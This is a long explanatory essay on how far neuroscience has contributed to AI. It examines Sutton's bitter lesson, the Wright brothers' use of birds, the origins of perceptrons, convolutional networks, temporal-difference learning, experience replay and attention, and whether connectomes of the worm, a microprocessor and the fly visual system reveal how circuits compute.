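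He acknowledged that neuroscientists tend to build toy models, concentrate on a single brain area or process, and set much of each model by hand. Machine-learning engineers need methods that work as part of a whole system and keep improving as it grows. An engineer would therefore have to take the principle and rebuild nearly everything around it. Gershman liked this more modest version and compared it to parenting advice, which is better treated as a list of things to try than as a set of rules.

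Neuroscience's contributions to artificial intelligence are hard to count. If a loose resemblance to the brain is enough, almost any successful method qualifies, and the claim that neuroscience inspired it means little. Gershman examined two of the most popular examples, image-recognition networks and reinforcement learning, and found that each drew only loosely on biology. Neuroscientists could test the claim more fairly by saying in advance which detail of the brain matters and what it should improve. Gershman complained that they had not yet been precise enough about this.

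Summerfield also thinks neuroscientists and psychologists can contribute their skill at designing experiments. Machine-learning researchers often care more about whether a system works than how it works. Gershman's example was Atari games, which some researchers declared "solved" once programs matched human scores, even though the programs needed far more practice than a person does. Their experimental skill is a real contribution, but it comes from studying behaviour and doesn't require a brain map.

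### Convergence

Gershman proposes a more limited use for brain research, which he calls convergence. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence of it in the brain, that is a clue the algorithm is on the right track, at least for building human-like intelligence. Hassabis and colleagues recommended a similar check. Such evidence is most useful when existing benchmarks can't distinguish between competing algorithms.

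Bayes's rule shows how much such a clue could be worth. Suppose an engineer gives a new algorithm a 10 percent chance of being on the right track. Neuroscientists would find signs of it in the brain 30 percent of the time if it is, and 3 percent of the time if it isn't. If they do find signs, the chance becomes

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.03) ≈ 53 percent

That would be well worth knowing before paying for a large training run. But Gershman's first argument partly undermines his second. If people tend to find evidence in the brain for whatever theory they already hold, false alarms will be common. If the false-alarm rate is 15 percent instead of 3 percent, the same finding raises the chance to only 18 percent.

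Matching a network's activity to a brain's can mislead in a similar way. Summerfield pointed out that a trained vision network matches activity in the visual cortex only modestly better than an untrained one, because much of the match comes from the images themselves. Gershman worried that a model could also raise its score by reproducing the behaviour of ion channels, which may have nothing to do with recognising objects.

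Convergence with the brain is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good algorithm. A chip can do things that neurons can't, so the best method for a computer may be one the brain doesn't use. Gershman thinks biology is a better guide when energy is scarce. When Harvard created an institute for the study of natural and artificial intelligence, he suggested limiting its computing power to the wattage of a light bulb, which is all a brain needs, but the directors didn't adopt the idea.

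### The bitter lesson

Gershman's argument is about where good ideas come from. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers' ideas about minds matter much less than researchers think, because general methods that exploit computation work best in the long run. The essay is among the most influential in AI research.

His evidence is historical. Researchers spent years putting human understanding of chess into programs, but the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching a huge number of positions. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs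 that looked for edges and simple shapes, then discarded most of these methods for networks that learn what to look for.

Sutton sees the same pattern in all four cases. Built-in knowledge helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying, but later it stops helping and may even get in the way. The breakthrough then comes from people who scaled up search and learning. He attributes this to computation getting steadily cheaper, while researchers usually plan around the amount available today.

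A rough calculation shows the force of this. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, it grows about a hundredfold in ten years. A shortcut that cuts the computation needed for a task by a factor of ten is therefore worth about five years:

1.5 years × log₂ 10 ≈ 5 years

If neuroscientists need more than five years to find a shortcut of that size, waiting for better chips would be quicker. The shortcut would still be worth having if it kept working at larger scales, but the shortcuts in Sutton's examples did not.

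The best reply is that the lesson applies to some kinds of borrowing from the brain but not to others. Sutton mainly objects to "building in how we think we think", such as simple ideas about space, objects or other people. He wants engineers to build in only "meta-methods" that can discover such things. A learning rule taken from the brain would be a meta-method, and so would a built-in way of deciding what is worth learning, if it was general enough. Copying an adult animal's entire wiring diagram, including whatever that animal had learned, would go against the lesson.

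Modern vision networks also keep some built-in structure, as Sutton acknowledges. Many use convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image. This builds in an assumption about the visual world, that an edge or an eye looks much the same wherever it appears. The assumption survived because it is simple and works at any scale. So the history supports building in a very small amount of knowledge.

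### Sutton on language models

People often cite the bitter lesson in defence of making language models larger, but Sutton is much less enthusiastic about them. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called them both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They use enormous amounts of both computation and human knowledge, and the supply of human text is finite. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, which would be another case of a more scalable method outperforming one that relies on human knowledge.

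In *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected to Sutton that researchers could start with a language model and then train it further by trial and error. Sutton agreed that nothing in principle rules this out, but said that in practice researchers get locked into the approach based on human knowledge. He admitted he was speculating about why.

Later developments have supported Patel's objection. Developers now routinely train language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and Sutton accepts that this makes a difference. He argues that a purely generative model can't make discoveries, because discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones, and such a model can't evaluate what it produces. But he says that systems that can test their output, including the mathematics program AlphaProof and the coding agent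 Claude Code, are "capable of true creativity and true discovery", according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*.

His remaining complaint is that a model's weights stay fixed after release. His proposed remedy, described in the interview with Sequoia Capital, is to give each weight its own step size, which the system would also learn, so that a new example changes only the weights it should. A related algorithm, continual backpropagation, keeps adding new units with random weights, because an ordinary network gets random weights only at the start of training and gradually uses them up.

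Sutton is now trying to build such a system. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that his new company, Oak Lab, aims to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. His co-founder, Khurram Javed, concedes that this is impossible today for the trillion-parameter model they have in mind, since just storing the parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts.

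The broader design is also unfinished. In a lecture in May, Sutton said the lack of reliable continual learning was the main reason he couldn't show large-scale examples, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). In July he told a conference in Shanghai that general AI might take another five, ten or even twenty years, according to 胡's *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (2026). His alternative is still a research programme, competing with language models that already do useful work.

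Sutton partly agrees with both sides of the argument about neuroscience. He told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, which is very close to the reasoning behind the embodied Turing test. He wants AI to learn more like an animal, but he treats animal learning as inspiration and not as a constraint. The remedies he describes are changes to an algorithm, and he doesn't think engineers need a map of an animal's brain to make them.

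### What the Wright brothers took from birds

Another popular argument is wrong about the history of flight, though its conclusion has some merit. Its proponents point out that aeroplanes don't flap their wings, and say that engineers achieved flight by understanding air and could ignore how birds do it.

The Wright brothers did study birds. In *How We Made the First Flight*, Orville Wright recalled that a book on ornithology aroused their interest in 1899. They were thinking mainly of gliding and soaring, in which a bird's wings hold it up without muscular effort. According to *The Wrights*, the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal was the first to demonstrate that air could support a man in flight. He had earlier studied storks and measured the lift of curved wings. So from the beginning, these engineers separated lift from flapping and borrowed only lift from birds.

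Birds may also have helped with control, which was the harder problem. In a May 1900 letter, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wilbur wrote that buzzards seemed to regain their balance after a gust "by a torsion of the tips of the wings". The brothers built gliders whose wings twisted in the same way. That autumn they camped at Kitty Hawk among soaring birds, which Wilbur estimated at a hundred. He told Chanute that watching them had settled several disputed points.

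Orville later played this down. Callander (1989), in *The Critical Twist*, quotes him as saying that learning the secret of flight from birds was "a good deal like learning the secret of magic from a magician", because people notice the trick once they know what to look for. Gershman's innocent-eye argument makes the same point, but Orville had tried to learn from nature himself. Callander also notes that the Wrights had read descriptions of birds' wing movements, and that Wilbur found a practical way to twist a wing while idly twisting a cardboard box in their bicycle shop.

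The Wright brothers' gliders still slipped sideways after they copied the twist of birds' wings, so they added fixed fins and then a movable rudder, although birds have no upright tail fin. When a glider produced less lift than they expected from Lilienthal's figures, they built a wind tunnel and tested small model wings.

The actual history of the Wright brothers' airplane gives some support to the idea of borrowing principles from the brain. A few observations of birds suggested what to try, and engineering tests determined what worked. The history gives much less support to large-scale brain mapping, because the Wrights could see a buzzard's wingtips from the ground and didn't need to map its muscles and feathers.

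Intelligence is harder to measure than flight. The Wrights could measure lift directly and knew when a machine had left the ground, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of intelligence and no single agreed test for it. This makes the brain more valuable to them as a working example than birds were to the Wrights, but it also makes it harder to tell which of the brain's features are essential to intelligence and which are incidental.

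### What scaled systems can do

The sceptics' strongest evidence is what AI can already do. As of December 2026, systems built mainly by scaling can solve very hard competition maths problems, write and debug software, and complete some freelance projects to a professional standard.

In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. DeepMind's AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. When Patel raised the Olympiad result, Sutton answered that mathematics is more like planning, whereas a machine has to learn from experience how the physical world works.

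Coding agents such as Claude Code write programs, run them and use the errors to correct their work. Sutton credits such systems with discovery, and his opinion carries some weight because he is otherwise a critic of language models.

The best measure of AI performance on freelance work is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in a paper of that name in October 2025. AI agents attempt real paid projects, and their score is the share of projects on which their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. That score and the Olympiad result are both more than a year old, so current systems can do at least as well and may do better.

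Defenders of neuroscience can point to gaps in physical skill, continual learning and efficiency, which Zador and colleagues expect to persist despite further scaling. Sutton told his Sequoia interviewers that fluent language is only about a fifth or a quarter of intelligence, though he gave no way of measuring this.

Mathematics and programming also provide unusually clear feedback. A proof checker accepts a proof or rejects it, and a program passes its tests or fails them, so a system can practise millions of times without a human judge. Much of the work people do, including freelance work such as design, has no such check, so success in mathematics and programming may not carry over to it.

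These results make it much harder to argue that AI must copy the brain to do advanced mental work. They don't rule out that neuroscience would speed up AI research, because nobody has compared progress with and without ideas from the brain. But they do raise the standard for such ideas, since a method that would have been a breakthrough in 2017 now has to improve on much stronger systems, and by more than the next round of scaling would.

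## Whether neuroscience produced the earlier advances in artificial intelligence

Many people expect neuroscience to help AI because they believe it has done so before. Zador and colleagues open *NeuroAI and Beyond* by claiming that the major leaps in AI "share a common origin: neuroscience". They say each leap came when somebody drew a specific insight from a specific finding about the brain and engineered it into an algorithm. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, likewise credits breakthroughs in neuroscience with enabling much of deep learning. Gershman thinks these advances drew only loosely on biology, and that more ideas have passed from AI to neuroscience than the other way.

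Three questions help to settle each case:

- Did the finding about the brain come first?
- Did the inventors use it?
- Was the borrowed part what made the method work?

For the five advances that advocates cite most often, the short answers are:

| Advance | Finding came first? | Inventors used it? | Borrowed part made it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial neuron and perceptron | Yes | Yes | Partly |
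| Convolutional networks | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Temporal-difference learning | Animal behaviour yes, dopamine no | The behaviour, yes | Partly |
| Experience replay | Not before the original algorithm | DeepMind did | Yes, but it already existed |
| Attention and the transformer | Yes | Doubtful | Probably not |

### The neuron as a switch

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described the neuron as a kind of switch. Their model neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. With two inputs worth 1 each and a threshold of 2, it fires only when both are on, which is the logical operation AND. With a threshold of 1, it fires when either is on, which is OR. Networks of these model neurons can compute more complicated logical functions.

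Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist, added learning in 1958. His perceptron changes its weights whenever it gives a wrong answer:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η(t − y)xᵢ

Here t is the correct output and y is the unit's output, both either 0 or 1. Suppose the weights are 0.2 and 0.4, both inputs are 1 and the threshold is 1. The total is 0.6, so the unit does not fire. If it should have fired, and η is 0.25, both weights rise by 0.25. The total for the same inputs is then 1.1, so the unit fires.

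The biology clearly came first here, and the inventors used it. Physiologists already knew that neurons send all-or-nothing spikes once something excites them enough. Early AI researchers also had no other example to study, because nervous systems were the only known systems that carried out complex computations, as the computer scientist Shimon Ullman points out in *Science*. Ullman calls the approach "highly reductionist", and it did leave out nearly everything about a neuron except the summing of its inputs and the threshold for firing.

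Those two features survive, in a smoother form, in today's networks, but they were not enough. A single perceptron cannot learn to fire when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each weight would have to reach the threshold by itself, so the two together would exceed it, and the unit would also fire when both inputs were on. (The threshold has to be above zero, or the unit would fire with no input at all.)

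Several layers of units can solve the problem. The standard way to train them is backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from calculus rather than a finding about neurons.

Psychologists contributed more to these advances than neuroscientists did. Slides from the National Academies workshop call cognitive science "an equally important player" and note that David Rumelhart, one of the first to discover backpropagation, was a cognitive psychologist. According to Hassabis and colleagues, a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists were the first to appreciate what the method meant for understanding intelligence. The same group promoted representing a word as a pattern of numbers across many units, as language models still do. Stanford Report's *The cognitive research behind AI's rise* (2024) also credits federally funded research on cognition with laying the groundwork for today's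 AI.

### Edge detectors in the cat's brain

Convolutional networks are the strongest example of neuroscience contributing to artificial intelligence. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported on single cells in the visual cortex of cats. The cells they called simple responded to light in one particular place. Most had an excitatory region beside an inhibitory one, which made them sensitive to bars and edges. Hubel and Wiesel later described complex cells, which respond to the same pattern over a wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, an artificial network modeled on these two types of cell. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a related network to read handwritten digits.

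A convolutional layer applies one small detector all over an image. A detector that covers 5 × 5 pixels fits in 96 × 96 = 9,216 positions on a 100 × 100 pixel image. All the positions share the same 25 weights, so the network has to learn only those 25, instead of the 230,400 it would need if each position had its own. A later pooling step may keep only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, so that the network can still detect a digit that has moved by a pixel or two.

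Gershman objects that weight sharing contradicted the biology from the beginning. It assumes that all the detectors in a layer are identical except for their position. Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells responded to patches of the visual world that varied in shape and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. Thirty-six of the cells responded to only one eye, and nine responded to either. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel also reported that these patches get larger further from the centre of gaze. Yet weight sharing became one of the most useful features of the design, because the network had much less to learn.

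Part of this objection goes too far, because variety among cells doesn't by itself rule out copying. A convolutional layer usually has many different detectors, each copied across the whole image. The larger patches away from the centre are a better argument, because the copies themselves would have to change there. There is also no known way for a brain to keep thousands of separate synapses equal while it learns. Weight sharing was therefore the engineers' own contribution.

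Engineers took local detectors, pooling and the stack of layers from biology. These ideas helped, but they weren't enough to produce a machine that could see. In *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (Middlebrooks, 2024), Zador says that researchers used to break vision into dozens of smaller problems, and that he lost count of the papers he read on optimal edge detection. For a long time, he says, adding engineers and computing power didn't produce a system that worked. Convolutional networks became the dominant approach in computer vision only after 2012, more than fifty years after the first recordings, once researchers had much larger datasets and faster chips.

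### Learning from surprise

Temporal-difference learning deals with a problem of timing. A reward often comes long after the events that led to it, and a learner has to work out which of them deserve the credit. In this method, the learner constantly predicts how much reward is still to come. Whenever its prediction changes, it learns from the change, without waiting for the final outcome. The error at each step is

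δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V(sₜ) is the predicted future reward in the current situation, rₜ₊₁ is the reward that arrives next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The learner then corrects its earlier prediction by a fraction α of the error:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + αδₜ

Suppose an animal sees a light, then hears a bell, then gets food worth 1. All its predictions start at 0, γ is 1 and α is 0.5.

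| Trial | Error when the bell rings | New prediction for the light | Error when the food arrives | New prediction for the bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

On the second trial the light gains value as soon as the bell rings, before the food arrives. After enough trials both predictions approach 1, and the food no longer causes an error. If the bell then rings and no food follows, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

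In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz's recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys showed much the same pattern. The neurons fired when a reward came as a surprise. After training, they fired at the signal that predicted the reward, and their firing dropped if the reward did not arrive. This is among the closest known matches between an algorithm and a brain.

But the algorithm came first. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed it during the 1980s, and Sutton published the main theoretical paper in 1988. The best-known paper linking it to dopamine appeared in 1997. Zador and colleagues describe Schultz's discovery first, although they acknowledge that Sutton and Barto had formalised the same signal independently. The dopamine work can't be the source of the algorithm, though it is good evidence that the algorithm resembles something in the brain.

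Sutton and Barto did draw on psychology. Hassabis and colleagues stress second-order conditioning, in which an animal that has learned to expect food after a bell also comes to value a light that precedes the bell. Temporal-difference learning explains this naturally, as the second trial in the table shows.

Gershman is less impressed by the connection. He compares two of Sutton and Barto's publications on conditioning, from 1981 and 1990. Both discuss largely the same experiments, but only the later one uses the temporal-difference algorithm. He argues that if the experiments had strongly inspired the algorithm, it should have appeared in the 1981 publication. In the years between, Sutton and Barto slowly worked out what problem they were trying to solve.

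This is convincing evidence that the experiments were not enough to produce the algorithm, but much weaker evidence that Sutton and Barto did not need them. They wanted to explain how animals learn as well as build machines that learn, so without the experiments they might have posed a different problem.

Some of this disagreement is about what "neuroscience" means. Hassabis and colleagues explicitly include psychology, so Pavlov's conditioning experiments on dogs count under their definition. That definition is reasonable for a general history, but it is too broad for judging the usefulness of brain maps, because conditioning experiments require no knowledge of the animal's brain.

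### Replaying old games

DeepMind's Atari player learned from random samples of its stored experiences, a method called experience replay. This broke up long runs of nearly identical screens. In a tennis game, for example, the program might otherwise have received many screens in a row with the ball on the left and adjusted its weights to suit only those. Replay also let the program learn from each experience more than once.

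Hassabis and colleagues write that experience replay was "directly inspired" by theories of how the hippocampus and cortex work together. Two of the four also worked on the Atari player, so they are well placed to know what DeepMind had in mind. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had introduced experience replay in reinforcement learning, under that name, in 1992, three years before the paper that set out the theory of complementary learning systems. Lin's reason was practical: it is wasteful to use an experience once and then throw it away.

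DeepMind may still have taken Lin's method seriously because of neuroscience, which would fit the advice of Hassabis and colleagues to check existing algorithms against the brain. If so, neuroscience helped produce one of the most important AI systems of the 2010s, but it did so by encouraging the use of an old method.

### A schoolboy's translation exercises

Attention is the mechanism at the centre of today's language models. It lets the network gather information about one word from other words in the text. For each word, the network gives the others a relevance score s and converts the scores into weights:

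aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network then uses these weights to average the numbers that represent the words, so the word "it" can take most of its meaning from the noun it refers to.

Zador and colleagues trace attention to the principle that the cortex must give its limited resources to whatever is relevant. Hassabis and colleagues write that primates examine a scene one region at a time, and that researchers built vision networks that took a series of "glimpses" in the same way. Other researchers then applied attention to a network's own memory, which led to better machine translation.

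Dzmitry Bahdanau, who invented attention for translation, gives a different account, which appears in Turing Post's *Who came up with the term "attention"?*. He recalls wanting a network to learn where to put a cursor in the sentence it was translating. A simpler version, in which two cursors moved in step, had worked only moderately well. The idea of letting the network learn the cursor's position came partly from translation exercises in his middle-school English lessons, when his gaze would shift back and forth between the two texts. He called the result RNNSearch, and Yoshua Bengio added the word "attention" to the paper's conclusion in one of the last rounds of editing.

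Bahdanau may misremember how he had the idea, and research on attention may have influenced Bengio's laboratory in ways he didn't notice. By his account, though, the useful observation was one that anyone could make about their own eyes. The method was already working when it was given the name "attention", which makes it sound like neuroscience.

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, relied on attention and dropped the step-by-step processing of earlier language networks, so a computer could train it on all the words in a passage at once. In the interview with Middlebrooks, Zador called transformers "almost a counterexample to the successes of NeuroAI". He said they bear very little resemblance to anything he expects to find in the brain, and that they succeeded because they suit GPUs so well.

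This is hard to reconcile with the 2026 paper, whose first author is Zador. Both statements can be true if "allocate resources selectively" is broad enough to describe both the brain and the transformer, but a principle that broad explains little about why transformers work so well.

Zador also acknowledged that, until the week he first used ChatGPT, he had wrongly believed that a language model would never be any good without some grounding in the physical world. He had argued about this with people at DeepMind and Google who were already using such models and told him that they worked. A leading advocate of NeuroAI was therefore wrong about the most important advance of the period, although one wrong prediction doesn't discredit a field.

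Zador and colleagues also write that the major architectures, from perceptrons to transformers, came out of academic research, and that industry "scaled them but did not generate them". That is wrong about the transformer and about convolutional networks, which Fukushima worked on at the Japanese broadcaster NHK in 1980 and LeCun at AT&T Bell Labs in 1989.

### Ideas that travel with people

Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, analysed citations between neuroscience and AI. In *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, 2026), he reports a growing but narrow connection. AI researchers draw mostly on classical concepts from neuroscience, while neuroscientists mostly adopt AI tools. Duarte thinks the recent achievements of AI owe neuroscience "surprisingly little" in how they work.

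Even *The brain as a blueprint* gives some support to this. The principles it describes as well established in deep learning are old. It recommends more recent discoveries, such as circuits of inhibitory cells and computing with brain rhythms, as things for AI researchers to try.

The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page summarises two replies to Duarte's essay. One points out that the absolute number of neuro-inspired AI papers is rising, and that many design choices in current AI parallel supposed properties of the brain. Parallels are weak evidence of influence, however, because engineers and evolution can reach similar solutions independently, as they did with temporal-difference learning.

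The other, stronger reply suggests that citations may understate the influence of neuroscience because people carried many of the ideas between the fields. DeepMind is a good example. Kim Stachenfeld, a researcher there, says in *Kim Stachenfeld on the dance between neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (Middlebrooks, 2024) that its neuroscientists were "bilingual" and published in both fields. Some of their best work had very little to do with the brain, including networks that simulate physical systems. Stachenfeld believes that training in neuroscience gives people different ways of thinking about a problem. By 2024 most of the group had moved away from neuroscience, partly because adding computation and data had become a dependable way to improve models.

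Influence of this kind would hardly show up in citations. It also supports training people in both fields more strongly than it supports collecting more brain data.

### If nobody had studied the brain

The most useful measure of neuroscience's contribution is how much longer AI would have taken without it. If researchers outside neuroscience had a 20 percent chance each year of finding a particular idea, they would have needed five years on average, but with a 2 percent chance they would have needed fifty.

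Without neuroscience, three of the five advances would probably have been delayed only briefly. Lin had experience replay before the relevant theory of memory, Sutton and Barto had their algorithm before the dopamine data, and Bahdanau apparently needed only his memories of school to come up with attention. Convolutional networks might have taken somewhat longer. But a digit can appear anywhere in an image, which is a good reason to use the same detector everywhere, and engineers had been sliding filters along signals for decades.

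The artificial neuron is the hardest case to judge. Statisticians were already using weighted sums to separate data into classes, so someone would probably have invented something like a perceptron without neuroscience. It is less clear that anyone would have stacked such units in layers and kept working on them for decades while the results were mostly disappointing.

Blake Richards, who works on both neuroscience and AI at McGill University, explains in Zador and colleagues' workshop report that modern AI grew out of a conflict between two approaches, one modeled on the brain's parallel processing and its ability to learn from experience, and another that represented intelligence as symbols and logical rules. Zador told Middlebrooks that when he was a graduate student, around 1990, "AI" meant only the symbolic approach, and people in his circles described their work on neural networks as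 the opposite of AI.

The brain gave those people a reason to keep going, because it showed that a network of fairly simple cells could be intelligent. This may be the most valuable thing AI has gotten from neuroscience, and it required very little detail about how brains work.

Nobody can rerun history to test whether these advances depended on neuroscience. When asked whether the early experiments on anaesthetised animals had been a necessary step, Zador wasn't sure they had been inevitable. The usual lists of successes also leave out the failures. Neuroscience would be a much better source of ideas if five good ones came from fifty attempts to copy the brain than if they came from five thousand, but there seems to be no count of the attempts. The lists also tend to come from people with something to gain. For example, *NeuroAI and Beyond* proposes a research programme as well as giving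 a history.

None of the five advances depended on a large-scale brain map. Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 results on which eye each cell responded to covered 45 cells, a tiny fraction of the number in the MICrONS map. Conditioning experiments needed only animals, a signal and a reward.

Apart from the worm's, which appeared in 1986, nobody had a complete connectome when researchers made these advances, so the advances don't show that maps are useless to AI. But advocates of mapping can't claim convolutional networks as a success for their approach. If anything, the history of those networks favours small laboratories that record from a few cells, which compete with mapping projects for the same grants.

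The history also suggests that engineers can use a finding from neuroscience when it is simple enough to state in a sentence. One example is "detect edges locally, then combine them in layers", which still worked after engineers had discarded nearly all the biology. For a large brain map to help AI as much, somebody would have to find a similarly simple principle in it.

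## Whether a wiring diagram shows how a brain computes

Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, so it is the obvious test of whether a map leads to principles of this kind. Jain and Lichtman recall that the first map took a decade to make and was part of an ambitious plan to relate the worm's genes, nervous system and behaviour. The plan led to landmark discoveries about how cells develop and die. But forty years later, nobody has achieved that synthesis or built a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does.

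The wiring map had a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. Varshney, Chen and colleagues were still working on that gap 25 years later, in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011). They thought knowing the wiring was probably necessary for understanding a nervous system, but perhaps not sufficient.

### The numbers missing from the worm's map

A simple model of a neuron in a network looks like this:

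τᵢ · dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + bᵢ + Σⱼ sᵢⱼ · aᵢⱼ · Nᵢⱼ · f(Vⱼ)

Vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i, and Nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses it receives from neuron j. A connectome supplies N, but it doesn't directly supply the sign s, which is +1 if the connection excites and −1 if it inhibits, or the strength a of a single synapse. It also leaves out the neuron's resting level b, its reaction time τ, and the function f that turns the sending neuron's voltage into a signal. Neuromodulators can change several of these.

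The missing numbers can decide what a circuit computes. Suppose two neurons inhibit each other, each with total strength w. The difference D between their voltages then follows

τ · dD/dt = −(1 − w)D + (difference between their inputs)

so any difference fades over a time of about τ/(1 − w). If τ is 20 milliseconds and w is 0.5, that time is 40 milliseconds, and the pair forgets its input almost at once. If w is 0.99 it is two seconds, which is long enough to add up evidence like the monkey neuron in Gershman's example. If w is above 1, the difference grows until one neuron silences the other, and the pair has made a choice. The wiring diagram would look identical in all three cases.

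Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured how signals travel between neurons in live worms (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023). They bred worms whose neurons respond to a targeted beam of light and glow when active. In 113 animals, they stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded how the other neurons in the head responded. This covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head.

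They compared the results with a model built from the connectome, which took connection strengths from synapse counts, signs from gene expression, and timing from standard assumptions. The wiring clearly mattered, because pairs that the model predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more. But the model's R² was below zero, meaning that its predictions were less accurate overall than guessing the average response for every pair.

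The team then used a computer to find the best-fitting strength and sign for every connection on the map. The fit improved but stayed poor, so strength and sign were only part of the problem. Signalling outside synapses was another part. The neuron RID has only a few, weak outgoing connections, but when the team stimulated it, three types of neuron that the model predicted would stay silent responded strongly. The responses shrank or disappeared in mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides, signalling molecules that drift through the tissue. A search for similar cases found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way.

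Biologists have begun to map this "wireless" signalling too. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* combines data on which neurons make each peptide with tests of which receptors that peptide activates. The resulting draft network is dense, and several of its hubs are neurons that few researchers had studied. Zanichelli and colleagues list further gaps, such as how quickly the worm's synapses act and how its ion channels behave.

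The worm may exaggerate the difficulty for larger animals. Randi and colleagues point out that diffusing peptides suit a very small body and might be slower or weaker across a mammal's brain. Their worms were also immobilised and less active than normal ones. There has been some progress since, including *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, which models a core group of neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards, only a small part of what a worm does.

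The same difficulty arises in artificial networks. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) used a "teacher" network to stand for the brain and trained a "student" network to reproduce its activity. The two had the same wiring but different neuron and synapse properties. The wiring was often not enough to determine how the network behaved. According to World Wide (2024), which hosts a seminar on the work, recording from a small subset of the teacher's neurons can remove the ambiguity. The remedy may therefore take much less work than measuring everything.

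### A chip with nothing missing

Even a complete set of numbers might not lead to understanding. Jonas and Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), using the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors. Because engineers know exactly what a transistor does, that was enough to build a simulation that runs *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

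The two researchers therefore had a perfect connectome, could record every transistor at once and could run any experiment they liked. They also knew how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves numbers between small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic. They applied standard neuroscience methods to the simulated chip to see whether any would reveal this process.

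One method was to damage the chip and see what it could no longer do. The researchers jammed each transistor in the "on" position, one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, any one of another 200 stopped two, and any one of another 186 stopped only one. Damaging any of the rest made no difference.

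None of the 186 is a "Donkey Kong transistor", because transistors have no connection with any particular game. One might belong to a circuit that adds two numbers, and a game would fail without it if starting that game required the sum. The failure is little evidence of what the transistor does, or of whether a fourth game would need it.

The other methods went wrong in similar ways:

- An algorithm that looks for cell types in connectomes sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type.
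- Some transistors became more active at particular levels of screen brightness, although they had no direct role in setting it.
- Average activity in patches of the chip had rhythms that looked like brain waves. They were by-products of the computation.
- A method for summarising the activity of all the transistors did find the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Both findings were correct, but they would not help anyone work out how the chip processes an instruction.

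Jonas and Kording see some use in connectomes, since the simulation depended on one. They also say they would have done better with a theory, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can search for them. This fits both Marblestone's plan to use a map to choose between theories and Gershman's complaint about the innocent eye.

The chip is also an unusually hard case because it is a general-purpose machine. The same transistors run every game, and each game's program comes from a cartridge. A brain circuit that evolved to do one job should be easier to work out from its wiring, and the fly's visual system has several such circuits.

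### Training the fly's wiring to see motion

The part of a fly's brain behind each eye consists of 700 to 900 columns with nearly identical wiring, one for each facet of the eye. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used the wiring of this region's motion-detecting pathways to build a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections.

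Their model neurons follow an equation much like the one above. The connectome supplied N, and gene-expression data supplied most of the signs. The team assumed that all neurons of one type have the same resting level and reaction time, and that synapses between the same two types have the same strength. That left 734 unknown numbers, whereas without a connectome there would have been well over a million.

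The team found the 734 numbers by using gradient descent to train the network to estimate how things move in clips from the animated film *Sintel*. A small second network turned the neurons' activity into the motion estimate, but it received the activity from only one instant at a time, so the fly's circuit had to detect the motion. The training used no recordings from real flies.

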